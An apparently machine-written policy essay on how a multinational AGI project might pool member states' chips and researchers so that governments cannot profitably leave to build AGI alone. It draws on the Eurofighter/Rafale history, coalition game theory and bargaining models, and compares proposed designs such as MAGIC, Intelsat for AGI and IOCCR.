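# Pooling compute and talent in a joint AGI project so that members cannot go it alone

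## What a joint AGI project is and why a member might leave it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do, but the term has no agreed definition. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite one definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A joint AGI project would be a single organisation that develops frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) on behalf of several governments and answers to them. No such project is running yet. The closest is a European laboratory for frontier models, a public-private venture with over €1 billion of initial funding, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

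A government that joins a joint AGI project can also leave it, and losing the governments best able to build AGI by themselves would hurt the project most. One remedy is to make membership more rewarding. Some proposals would also have members hand over the chips and researchers they would need to build AGI alone, and give up the legal freedom to do so.

### The member that left

In the early 1980s France, West Germany, Britain, Italy and Spain set out to build a fighter aircraft together. Their chiefs of staff agreed on its main characteristics in December 1983, but France left within two years. Lorell, Raymer and colleagues (1995) trace its departure to disputes over who would lead the design and whose engine the aircraft would use in *The Gray Threat*, a study for the US Air Force. France also wanted a much lighter aircraft than its partners did, one that could operate from a carrier and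 sell well abroad.

Workshare made things worse. Sancho Gonzalez (1990), in *NATO Armaments Cooperation*, reports that the partners had agreed in October 1984 to give France, Britain and West Germany 24.5% of the work each, with the rest going to Italy and Spain. In June 1985 Dassault, the French manufacturer, asked to lead the project and take 46% of the work, which British Aerospace called "unthinkable". France withdrew in July. In August, at Turin, Britain, West Germany and Italy launched the programme that became the Eurofighter and invited the other two to join. France declined, but Spain accepted within weeks. Spain had turned down a full partnership in the French aircraft because it expected more industrial benefit from the joint one.

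The demonstrator for France's own fighter, the Rafale, flew in July 1986, a year after France left the joint programme. Dassault could move that fast because it had never stopped working alone. The French government had ordered the demonstrator in April 1983, the same month that planners from the five air forces first met in Paris to discuss a common aircraft. *Prospects for the French Fighter Industry in a Post-Cold War Environment* (Simon, 1993) describes a French drive for self-sufficiency in arms, especially fighters, since the country left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. An earlier joint fighter had collapsed in 1981, partly over the same disputes about French leadership and the choice of engine, according to the RAF's *Eurofighter Typhoon*, and the companies had kept developing their own designs during that programme too.

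France had a good *solo option* in 1985. In an AGI project, the solo option is what a member could expect to get by leaving and building frontier AI alone; bargaining theorists call it an outside option. It can be attractive even if it is expensive. *FCAS* (2026), an analysis by the French think tank IRIS, puts the cost of the Rafale programme at more than €50 billion in 2026 prices for 178 aircraft, and that of the Eurofighter at more than €90 billion for nearly 500. On those rough figures, each Rafale cost about 50% more than each Eurofighter. For the extra money, France got an aircraft that suited its navy and that no foreign partner could hold up.

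Germany tried to leave in 1992 from a weaker position. Its defence minister, Volker Rühe, wanted something cheaper now that the Cold War was over. In July a British minister told Parliament that Germany did not intend to take part in production, though it would honour its obligation to complete development (Hansard, 1992). By November Germany had agreed to stay. Lorell and colleagues list its alternatives as American aircraft, Russian aircraft or the Rafale, none of them easy to accept politically or economically. Germany's main aerospace company also depended heavily on the joint programme, and earlier ministers had agreed to heavy penalties for withdrawal, so we cannot tell how much the lack of a good alternative influenced the decision to stay. But a member without a good alternative can still win concessions for staying. Germany got a later production date, permission to fit cheaper equipment,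 and a cut in its planned order from 250 aircraft to 140.

The successor programme also failed in June 2026, when France and Germany gave up their joint fighter because Dassault and Airbus could not agree on how to build it, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). Air Data News' *Dassault leaves door open to new fighter partners after FCAS collapse* reports that Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, then told a French Senate committee that France could develop the next one independently, as it had in the 1980s. IRIS thinks this is unrealistic because a national programme would cost at least close to €100 billion for around a hundred aircraft. The disagreement matters for AGI because governments can misjudge whether they could succeed alone, so a coalition may lose a member that leaves to build something it will never finish.

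### What a member would need to build AGI alone

Developers train a frontier model by running a very large neural network over enormous quantities of text and other data. After each step, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. In later rounds, developers reward the model for completing tasks such as writing working code. The result is a file of parameters that anybody with a copy and enough chips can run. The main inputs to training are compute, methods and researchers.

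Compute means specialised chips and the data centres and power that support them. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and estimate the total for a text model at roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of text fragments it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips around five weeks at the speeds they reach in practice. Hausenloy and colleagues want an exclusive project, meaning one whose members agree that nobody may train frontier AI outside it. In 2023 they suggested making outside training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal, a threshold that frontier runs have since far exceeded. They chose to control compute because chips are physical objects, which inspectors can find more easily than algorithms.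 They also quote an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, probably about thirty, could at that time gather enough chips to train a leading model.

Methods are the network designs, training procedures, and ways of choosing and preparing data used to build a system. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, so the number of chips a lone builder needs for a given system falls over time. Methods also cost almost nothing to copy. Researchers invent them, and know from experience why a training run is failing or which published ideas stop working at scale. Much of that knowledge exists only in their heads.

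In 1985, Dassault's factories, designs and engineers gave it the equivalent of the full set. Few governments have the full set for AI. The leading companies are American and Chinese, and European countries agreed to their joint laboratory partly to reduce reliance on them. Threatening to leave and build AGI would therefore give most members little leverage at the start. It might give them more later, because a joint project can create options for going it alone that members did not have when they joined. Lorell and colleagues found that Spanish industry gained far more technology and expertise from the Eurofighter programme than it could have got by building a foreign fighter under licence, and that it reached the cutting edge in composite materials.

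### A prize for whoever is first

The Rafale entered service in 2001 and the Eurofighter in 2003, and both found foreign buyers. AGI may not leave room for two competing projects. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build the next, and an early lead could widen until nobody else can close it. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers and notes from the research organisation Forethought, describes an extreme case in which a large enough "intelligence explosion" could turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

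A prize like that can give a member a reason to leave. Suppose AGI is worth 100, all of it goes to the winner, and four members share equally in a project that is certain to win, so each expects 25. A member that rates its own chance of getting there first at 40% expects 40 from leaving, before costs, while one that rates its chance at 10% expects only 10 and should stay. Even the stronger member might stay, because leaving carries a 60% chance of ending up with nothing, and a cautious government may prefer a certain 25. The temptation also depends on how much of the gain would go to the first builder, which nobody knows. Forethought makes its warning conditional on a sufficiently large intelligence explosion.

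A member might also leave to move faster. A joint project that puts safety first will sometimes be slow on purpose. Under the plan of Hausenloy and colleagues, the organisation would stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe, and they concede that safer designs carry a "safety tax" in speed and capability. A member that leaves can keep building while its former partners wait. It may also take useful methods with it, such as techniques for getting the same capability out of smaller models. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that these techniques could make the largest models much stronger if they spread. Each member can see that the others have the same incentives, and one that expects a partner to leave has a reason to leave first.

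### Raising the value inside, lowering the value outside

A coalition can keep a member by offering it more money, votes or access to the finished systems. The fighter partners could have met Dassault's demand in 1985, but the extra 21.5 percentage points would have come out of the other partners' shares. Forethought favours a version of this approach in which the United States would run an AGI project day to day and the other members would have a real say over a small number of decisions. That makes membership easier for the strongest state to accept but leaves the others with less control. Such offers become hard to make when several members have good solo options, because the gains from cooperating may not be enough to satisfy everyone.

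The coalition can also make a member worse off outside it. The familiar method is to punish a member after it leaves, through sanctions, tariffs or a cut in supplies. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that members impose export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment, against both states that refuse to sign and signatories that break the rules. Germany's penalties for quitting the Eurofighter are another example. But a member that leaves still has its existing chips and staff, and its former partners must be willing to punish it despite the harm to themselves. That willingness is least credible when the leaver is the strongest member, because the others may depend on it for trade or defence. Export controls also take time to hurt a country that has already stocked up, and it may finish a training run first.

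Pooling reduces members' ability to go it alone from the outset, before anyone is thinking of leaving, whereas punishment only threatens to reduce it if they leave. Members might put their chips in data centres that no single government can operate without the others, have their best researchers work for the project, and forbid large training runs anywhere else. A government that later wants to leave is then less able to build AGI alone, whether or not its partners are willing to retaliate.

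Eurofighter production is pooled a little in this way. Each of the four countries assembles its own aircraft, but Italy makes the left wings for all of them, Spain the right wings, Britain the front fuselages and Germany the main centre fuselages. A partner that left would keep an assembly line but could make only part of an aircraft. It would also keep its engineers, so the pooling is only partial. IRIS's *SCAF* (2026), on the collapse of the successor programme, suggests that Dassault and Airbus might have stayed aligned if they had planned from the start on a joint entity to manage it, or even a common military aircraft company. It adds that Dassault would have opposed the idea. Dassault also had the most expertise in combat aircraft, and so the most to give up.

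An AGI coalition that tried pooling would face that resistance when members joined, and other difficulties afterwards. Making it less valuable to leave might keep a member in, or it might mainly help the other members extract concessions from it. Chips may be far easier to pool than people or ideas. Partners would want proof that no member was hiding compute or secretly training a model. Even if a member honestly gave up its capacity, better chips and methods might let it rebuild what it had lost. The states with the best prospects outside the coalition would have to agree to all of this while they could still go alone.

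## How lowering the value of leaving holds a coalition together

Economists who study environmental treaties have a simple test of whether members will stay. They call an agreement internally stable if no member could do better by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider could do better by joining. Both rules come from a 1983 paper on price-fixing cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues, according to Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. For each member, internal stability requires:

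payoff inside the coalition ≥ payoff after leaving it

A state that gets a payoff of 20 inside the coalition and expects 23 outside will leave. Its partners can keep it by giving it another 3 or by lowering its payoff outside by 3. Grabisch and colleagues add a loss from leaving, which could be of money or reputation, to the condition for a coalition to be stable. They find that this can make larger coalitions stable.

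Without a penalty for leaving, climate coalitions in economists' models are usually tiny, and Nordhaus (2015) explains why in *Climate Clubs*. Two countries that cooperate will each set a carbon price that reflects the damage to both, and both gain. Each additional member pushes the agreed price further above what a country would choose alone, so each member could save more by dropping out while the others kept cutting emissions. In a simple version with ten identical countries, the countries form five separate pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient level.

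Nordhaus's remedy is a club whose members would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. His calculations suggest that a fairly low tariff would bring most countries in, as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than about $50. The tariff works by making countries worse off outside the club, and it gives members nothing extra for cutting emissions.

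Pooling chips and researchers would also make it worse to be outside the coalition, but only for states that had joined and then left. A tariff hits every outsider, including countries that never signed, so it encourages joining as well as discouraging leaving. By contrast, a state that never joins a pooled AGI project keeps all its chips and staff and can build AGI as well as it could before.

The gain from leaving also has a different source than it does in a climate treaty. A country that quits a climate treaty benefits from the emission cuts its former partners go on making, and would lose that benefit if they gave up too. In some models of climate cooperation, nobody wants to leave because one exit would bring down the whole agreement. A state that left to race for AGI would usually prefer its former partners to stop cooperating, because together they would be its strongest rival. It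 might be glad to see the project continue, though, if the project was going slowly for the sake of safety. A pooled project therefore deters exit better if the remaining members can keep working quickly without the one that left.

### When members can leave together

Internal stability covers only one departure at a time, but two or three states might leave an AGI project together and start a smaller one. Game theorists account for this with the *core*, the set of ways to divide a coalition's gains so that no member or group could get more by working on its own. If no such division exists, the core is empty, and some member or group will be better off leaving no matter how the gains are shared.

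Suppose that states A, B and C would produce something worth 100 together. Alone, A would make 50, B 30 and C 10. In pairs, A and B could make 90, A and C 70, and B and C 50. The coalition can give each state at least what it would make alone, since those amounts add up to only 90. To keep every pair in as well, it would have to give A and B at least 90 between them, A and C at least 70, and B and C at least 50. These minimums add up to 210 and count each state's share twice, so the coalition would need 105 to meet them. Since it has only 100, the core is empty, which means that no division of the 100 would leave every state and every pair with at least what they could make on their own.

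One solution is to add 5 to the total. With 105 to divide, shares of 55, 35 and 15 give every pair exactly what it could get by leaving. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) studies payments of this kind, which an outside party makes on condition that nobody leaves. The cost of stability is the smallest payment that works. Even if groups never lose value by merging, the upper limit for a coalition of n members is √n − 1 times what the whole coalition makes, and some large coalitions need close to that much. For nine members, the limit is twice the coalition's output. A project that included the strongest AI powers would struggle to find an outsider rich enough to pay.

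Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013), in *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, study the opposite approach of making it less valuable to break away. They call the reduction a tax. It could be a fine imposed by some authority, but they also mention breakaway groups whose value erodes over time once the full coalition has formed, which is close to what pooling would do. In the example, taking 3.33 from the value of every breakaway group, whatever its size, is enough to hold the coalition together. Taking 1.67 for each departing state also works, because a pair then loses 3.33 in total.

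| Who leaves | Value outside | After a cut of 3.33 per group | After a cut of 1.67 per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 46.67 | 48.33 |
| B | 30 | 26.67 | 28.33 |
| C | 10 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| A and B | 90 | 86.67 | 86.67 |
| A and C | 70 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| B and C | 50 | 46.67 | 46.67 |

The pairs' demands now add up to 200, twice what the coalition has, so it can only just meet them. Shares of 53.33, 33.33 and 13.33 keep everyone in. The coalition needs no outside money, and nobody pays the tax unless somebody leaves. Zick and colleagues prove that the smallest taxes that stabilise a coalition never reduce what the whole coalition makes. In practice, pooling might well reduce it, for example if moving chips and people delays the work.

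The loss does not have to be certain. Suppose each state joining a breakaway has a 5% chance of contributing nothing, perhaps because it fails to get its chips back. A and B could then expect about 85 as a pair instead of 90, and the three pairs' demands would add up to about 198, which is low enough for the coalition to hold.

Pooling has to lower the value of leaving for groups of states as well as for single states. If it cut the value of all three solo options in the example to zero but left the value of each pair unchanged, the core would still be empty, because some pair could do better by leaving however the gains were divided. An arrangement would have this problem if no government could run the project's data centres alone but any two could run them together.

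The members would also care which groups pooling weakened. Lowering the value of B and C's joint option alone by 10 would also hold the coalition together, but the only stable division would then be 60 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C, which gives A the entire gain from cooperating. Lowering the value of A and B's joint option by 10 instead would give the entire gain to C.

### Who pays for the stability

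Real pooling would take the most compute and talent from whichever state had the most. Suppose a leading state and a follower can produce 100 units of value together, while alone the leader would expect 70 and the follower 10. Cooperation then adds 20, and if they split that equally, the leader gets 80 and the follower 20.

Now suppose both join and then bargain again after pooling has cut the leader's solo option to 20 and left the follower's at 10. Their solo options now total only 30, so cooperation is worth an extra 70, and each gets 35 of it. The leader's share falls to 55 and the follower's rises to 45, solely because the leader's threat to leave is weaker.

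A leader that saw this coming would refuse to join, because 55 inside is less than the 70 it could expect by staying out. A pooled project therefore has to meet two conditions for every member:

- *Entry condition:* membership is worth at least the state's solo option before pooling.
- *Staying condition:* membership is worth at least the state's solo option after pooling.

The leader in the example easily meets the staying condition (55 against 20) but fails the entry condition (55 against 70). Pooling makes the staying condition easier to meet by lowering the value of going alone after a state has joined. It doesn't make the entry condition easier to meet, and can make it harder by shrinking the share the leader expects to receive.

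The leader could give up only part of the value of its solo option. When the states split the gains equally, the leader's share is half of 100 plus half the difference between its remaining solo option and the follower's. The share is at least 70 only if the leader's remaining option is at least 40 higher than the follower's. If the follower's option is worth 10, pooling could lower the leader's option from 70 to 50, but no further.

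Lowering the value of both states' options by the same amount would leave their shares unchanged. If pooling cut the leader's option to 60 and the follower's to zero, they would still get 80 and 20. But the follower's option is worth only 10, so equal cuts can't go beyond that. The follower could also pay the leader to join. If pooling would leave the leader with 55, an advance payment of 15 would bring it up to the 70 it could have had alone, and the follower would keep 30 instead of 10. Or the two could fix their shares permanently at 80 and 20, which would satisfy the leader if it trusted the follower to keep the promise after the chips were pooled.

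Pooling might also make the project itself more valuable, since members that cannot race each other have less reason to hide their work or keep a national programme in reserve. But that effect alone would satisfy the leader only if it raised the total from 100 to 130.

These two states did not need pooling at the start, since both were better off inside the project with shares of 80 and 20, but pooling would help if their prospects changed. If a breakthrough raised the leader's solo option to 95, the two states' solo options would add up to more than 100. No division could then satisfy both, and the leader would leave. If its chips were in a common pool, the same breakthrough might be worth much less to it outside the project. The case for pooling is strongest when members expect large changes that they cannot predict, which is also when a leader has most reason to remain able to leave.

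### When a weaker solo option changes nothing

An equal split of the gains gives a state more when its solo option is better, even if it would never use that option. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that whether solo options affect the shares depends on what pushes the two sides to agree. If talks might collapse at any moment and leave each side with its solo option, those options affect the shares. But if the sides can talk for as long as they like, and the only pressure to agree is that delay leaves them worse off, a solo option matters only when it is better than what the state would get by bargaining without it, because a threat to leave for something worse isn't credible.

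Suppose the leader and the follower are equally patient and neither gets anything while they argue. With no solo options, they would split the 100 equally. The follower's solo option is worth 10, which is less than 50, so removing it would change nothing. The leader's is worth 70, so the follower has to offer it 70 and keeps 30. If pooling lowered the leader's option to 60, its share would fall to 60. Once the option fell to 50, they would split the 100 equally, and further cuts would not change the shares.

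Most governments are probably in the follower's position on AGI, so taking away a few of their national data centres would not make them more likely to stay. For the leader, the entry condition becomes stricter. It gets 70 whether it joins or stays out, so it would reject any pooling that reduced its bargaining power even slightly, unless it were compensated.

Members might also fight over how well each could wait out a dispute. A state with the project's data centres on its soil might keep using the AI systems while talks dragged on, so it could hold out for better terms even if it had no prospect of building AGI alone.

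It is hard to know which kind of bargaining a joint AGI project would involve. A fast race would make sudden breakdown more likely, in which case members' options to go it alone would affect the bargaining even if nobody used them. But disputes over budgets and who does what could drag on for years, as the European fighter negotiations did.

### The odds for the first state to defect

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in enforcement of rules, apply the staying condition to an AI agreement between two major powers. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it, for example by training a forbidden model. If the other finds out, it drops its own restraint and the two race. Neither power has a reason to cheat if:

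U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The 1 on the right is the value of continuing to cooperate. U(W) is the value of winning the race, so a U(W) of 2 means winning is worth twice as much as cooperating. P(doom) is the probability that a race would end in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI systems or fighting a ruinous war. P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect would win. The left side is therefore a state's expected value from defecting, with losing the race counted as zero.

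With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. If U(W) is 2, that limit drops to 0.56. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise. States that mainly want to keep what they have would put U(W) near 1, while states that value each extra bit of territory and resources as much as the last would put it between 2 and 10. The P(doom) figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double that because the survey allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate, and because it probably left out lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war.

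Pooling would lower P(W|D), a defector's chance of winning. In an ordinary treaty, each side keeps its chips. If the two are equally strong and detection is very fast, the first defector has about an even chance of winning. That is only slightly below the ceiling of 0.56, and if winning were worth more than about 2.2 times as much as cooperating, even instant detection would not hold the treaty together. A member that left a pooled project would start with much less than its former partners, so its chance could be well below half. With P(doom) still at 0.1 and winning worth five times as much as cooperating, the agreement would hold if that chance were under 0.22. States that value winning that highly may need pooling for any agreement to hold.

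But Aarne and Petrie take the defector's chance of success as given, so their model can't be used to estimate how much a particular transfer of chips would lower it. Some arrangements might raise it. They point out that if hardware enforces an agreement, the first state to break the enforcement gets a bigger advantage, because its rivals' chips are still restricted. A government that seized pooled data centres on its own territory would gain its partners' chips along with its own.

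Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join as the same game with unequal starting positions. Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of winning outside the project and U(W) is 1.5. If P(doom) were 0.1, racing would be worth 1.08 to the leader and it would not join. If P(doom) were 0.2, racing would be worth 0.96 and it would join. Now suppose that pooling would cut the leader's chance of winning to 30% if it joined and then left. With P(doom) at 0.1, leaving would be worth only about 0.4, so the leader would stay once it had joined, but it would still have no reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make cooperation more valuable to the leader. Pooling could make cooperation less valuable to the leader, since it would have less power to demand a good share afterwards.

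In the model, losing the race is no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. This assumption makes defection look less attractive than it is. If losing were worth half as much as cooperating, the ceiling would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

The inequality can also err in the opposite direction when the risk of catastrophe is high. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) above one third, it holds even for a state certain to win. Aarne and Petrie note that such a state could use part of its lead to make its work safer, so it might still be tempted to leave. They also assume two players and an agreement that collapses at the first detected breach. A joint project with several members might overlook a small violation or carry on without the offender.

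### Exit in the newer race models

The closest recent work on joining and leaving concerns pauses, in which each country keeps its chips at home. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that agree to stop advancing their AI and pay to monitor each other. The monitoring has to be good enough to make secretly restarting unattractive, and its cost low enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. In Gan's example, a race is worth 1.0 to each country, cooperation 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, and an undetected breakout 3.2. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating worth less on average than cooperating. At that level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time, which is frightening if a single success would be decisive.

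In Gan's model, a country that refuses to sign gets the value of a race, and one that cheats and gets caught gets the same value minus what it spent on monitoring, so joining does not weaken a country. If pooling reduced the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.8, the same formula would require only about half as much monitoring. If it reduced that value to 2.5 or less, a country would gain nothing by cheating, even if no one were monitoring it. Pooling might therefore partly replace inspections, though partners would still have to check that a member had handed over its chips. Gan also finds that a breakout becomes faster the longer a pause lasts, because stocks of chips keep growing, and that the example agreement becomes too expensive to police after about 19 months.

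*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Both risk a disaster if the more capable one gets ahead of what is safe. If that risk is high enough, they can hold back without any agreement. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A secret programme would similarly make a coalition harder to sustain, because the member running it would have a better solo option than its partners thought, and pooling the chips they knew about would not remove that option.

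The weaker state may be the one most tempted to break an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing, where the winner of a race runs a 15% risk of losing control of its AI. If the winner gets everything and small differences in capability matter a lot, the paper's formulas imply that two equal states will stick to a mutual pause only if each thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If one state has enough of a lead to win 73% of the time when both pause, its threshold drops to about 0.4, while the follower's rises to about 2.8. The leader can wait because it will probably win anyway, whereas the follower needs to race to have much chance.

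In the bargaining example, by contrast, the leader was the state hardest to satisfy. The results differ because a pause in Roussel's model leaves the leader's advantage intact and the prize still to be won. An exclusive project would end the separate contest, so a leader would give up a prize it expected to get by waiting. Sharing the prize makes restraint easier for both states. If the loser of the race still got 30% of what the winner did, the threshold for two equal states would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

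*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs from racing unchanged. Pooling would change those payoffs, as would tariffs, fines or a promise to share the gains. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a different penalty for companies that share compute and data through an intermediary. A company that secretly bypassed the intermediary to avoid its fee would lose access to all later deals. This works only if the company cares enough about those deals, and a company or state on the verge of AGI might not need them.

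A treaty could instead let members leave but make them give notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an agreement that caps the size of training runs, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The aim is to let members respond if an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. In a pooled project, notice would also deny a departing member the advantage of surprise. But a member that could buy chips might use those four months to build a replacement data centre and be ready to train as soon as it left. A longer notice period would protect the others more but make joining riskier. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out, because their views on AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views in other areas of policy.

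## What each proposed design takes from its members

In the bargaining examples, pooling lowered the value of going it alone by a round number. A real agreement would have to specify what each member gives up. A government could hand over chips, researchers or money, promise not to train large models at home, or let its partners veto what it does with the project's data centres. Some of these are easier to take back than others. A state that has only promised not to train large models can start on the day it leaves, while a state whose chips are in another country has to replace them first.

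Most of the people who have designed joint AGI projects mainly wanted to make AI development safer or control over it more legitimate, not to stop members from leaving. How their designs would affect a member's ability to pursue AGI alone usually has to be inferred from the rules they chose.

### One permitted laboratory

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would run the only facility in the world allowed to do AI research beyond a defined level of capability. Hausenloy and colleagues would have each member state order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to refuse training runs above a set size, and members would verify one another's enforcement. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds a middle tier to the plan. MAGIC, or a regulator it had certified, would supervise training runs below the ban threshold but above a "danger threshold".

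Members would mainly give up the legal freedom to train frontier models. They would also jointly support the facility, and might keep a directory of AI chips. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the best researchers to join voluntarily, for the funding, the prestige and resources unavailable elsewhere. Governments would not have to give up their data centres. Companies could still train narrow systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud, and would need chips for that.

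A member that left would therefore still have its chips and any frontier models its companies had trained before the ban. It would lose the scientists who stayed behind, and the remaining members' export controls would make it hard to buy new chips. But it might not start far behind MAGIC, which would first try to build provably safe systems that match existing ones and would attempt more capable systems only after that had worked. A large state that left after two years with its old models and chips could be level with MAGIC or even ahead.

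Smaller members would be worse placed to go it alone. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. They propose this to protect secrets, but it would also leave most members with little to take with them if they quit.

The case for MAGIC rests on safety. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that AI systems can improve quickly during training, so inspecting them only once they are finished is too late. They conclude that advanced development has to happen in one closely watched place and stop everywhere else. Their argument does not depend on the risk that a government might leave. They set political feasibility aside and give no voting rules or terms for leaving. Miotti adds an emergency system through which world leaders could halt training or withdraw a model already in use.

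### A shareholding with a ban attached

The most detailed rules are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that includes a draft treaty. The note describes its specifics as a best guess that is almost certainly wrong in places. It proposes an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, named after the body that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. It would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries, including China, could join later.

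Members would pay for the project in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members, with half split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Members would also need the organisation's approval for any training run above a threshold and have to let it verify that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research.

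Votes are allocated by shareholding, except that companies and individuals get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, according to the note's summary, also the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

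The draft treaty leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree, which could let the United States take every major decision alone. If nobody had yet bought any of the 23%, and unsold shares did not count, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough. It would have the same percentage if companies bought the entire 23% and shares without votes were left out of the total. If voting countries held all the shares, it would need almost 15 more percentage points, about what the other eight founders have together. With the requirement restored, the United States would always need five of those eight, and any four founders could block it.

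If the United States joined, it could no longer train frontier models without approval and, under the stricter voting rule, could not deploy them alone. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Each founder would be able to shut the data centres down and, if the technology allowed, would hold part of the encrypted models. This is a form of *joint custody*, under which no single member can use or keep the project's chips or models without the others. Forethought says these provisions are meant to restrict exit, to guard against the United States taking full control after the project has built AGI.

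Forethought justifies the ban on outside training differently. It wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments, hold back harmful uses and keep its models from being stolen. The ban would also make a member less able to leave, though this is an inference.

The other founders have less to lose individually, because few of them could build AGI alone, but they have leverage as a group. Forethought says that before the United States agreed to a joint project, they could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or build a rival "Airbus for AGI". A secure chip supply is one of the main things the United States would gain from the deal, so the allies would give up much of their leverage by joining. The design therefore lowers the value of a joint departure by the allies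 more than the value of any single ally's solo option.

A state that left the project but trained no frontier models could remain in good standing. It would lose its votes and the right to buy frontier chips, but could still buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a small share of the profits. A state that left to build its own AGI would also lose these benefits, and members would exclude it from AI-related trade.

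Members would also keep any chips they had bought for themselves. Membership includes the right to buy frontier chips, so a government could build up a national stock for years without breaking the ban, then leave and use it. The United States would have a further advantage because the project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and Forethought gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. If the United States left, most of the people with the relevant experience would probably still be working for American companies. The draft has no withdrawal clause, so it is unclear what would happen to a departing member's shares or to the project's data centres on its territory.

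### Moving the chips themselves

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would let members keep their national chips, but the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), a 2026 design, would take most of the chips that matter for frontier AI. Member states would concentrate frontier compute, both for training new models and for running finished ones, at a few supervised sites, starting with the largest existing training centres and gradually merging them. Governments would use the organisation's AI systems for approved purposes, on chips it tracked, and members would share the technologies the systems produced.

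Research using more than a set amount of compute would be legal only at the supervised sites. The limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient, so members would have to give up more of their own research without signing anything new.

An executive with wide powers would run the organisation at first, modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which began managing the coal and steel industries of six western European states in 1952. Governments would check the executive, and a parliament could dismiss it. A large enough minority of member states could pause development against the executive's wishes or shut down the chips remotely. The plan gives 30% of members as an example but allows that the threshold might need to be above half.

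If a member with no site on its territory left, it would lose access to the organisation's models and to most of its former compute. A member that hosted a site could try to keep the site's chips when it left. Under the plan, the other members would then switch off the chips remotely or, as a last resort, destroy the site with missiles. For that reason, the sites would be far from cities.

Under this plan, the organisation is supposed to have so much more compute, and so much better AI, than any departing state that no government would gain by defecting. This would be true only if the leading AI powers had joined and the chips had actually moved. In the early stages, the supervised sites would be the existing training centres, many of them in the United States, and a government that changed its mind then would keep most of its ability to go it alone. Once the situation was stable, governments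 would regain control of more of the chips used to run the organisation's models, under quotas that take account of population and need. Leaving would then become easier again, although those chips would be for approved and monitored uses only.

The plan also differs in how it gets states to join. It would have governments such as France and Britain announce in advance that they might act against states developing advanced AI outside a cooperative framework, beginning with milder measures such as trade restrictions. Like Nordhaus's tariff, these measures would leave states that never joined worse off.

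### An alliance that its leader could leave

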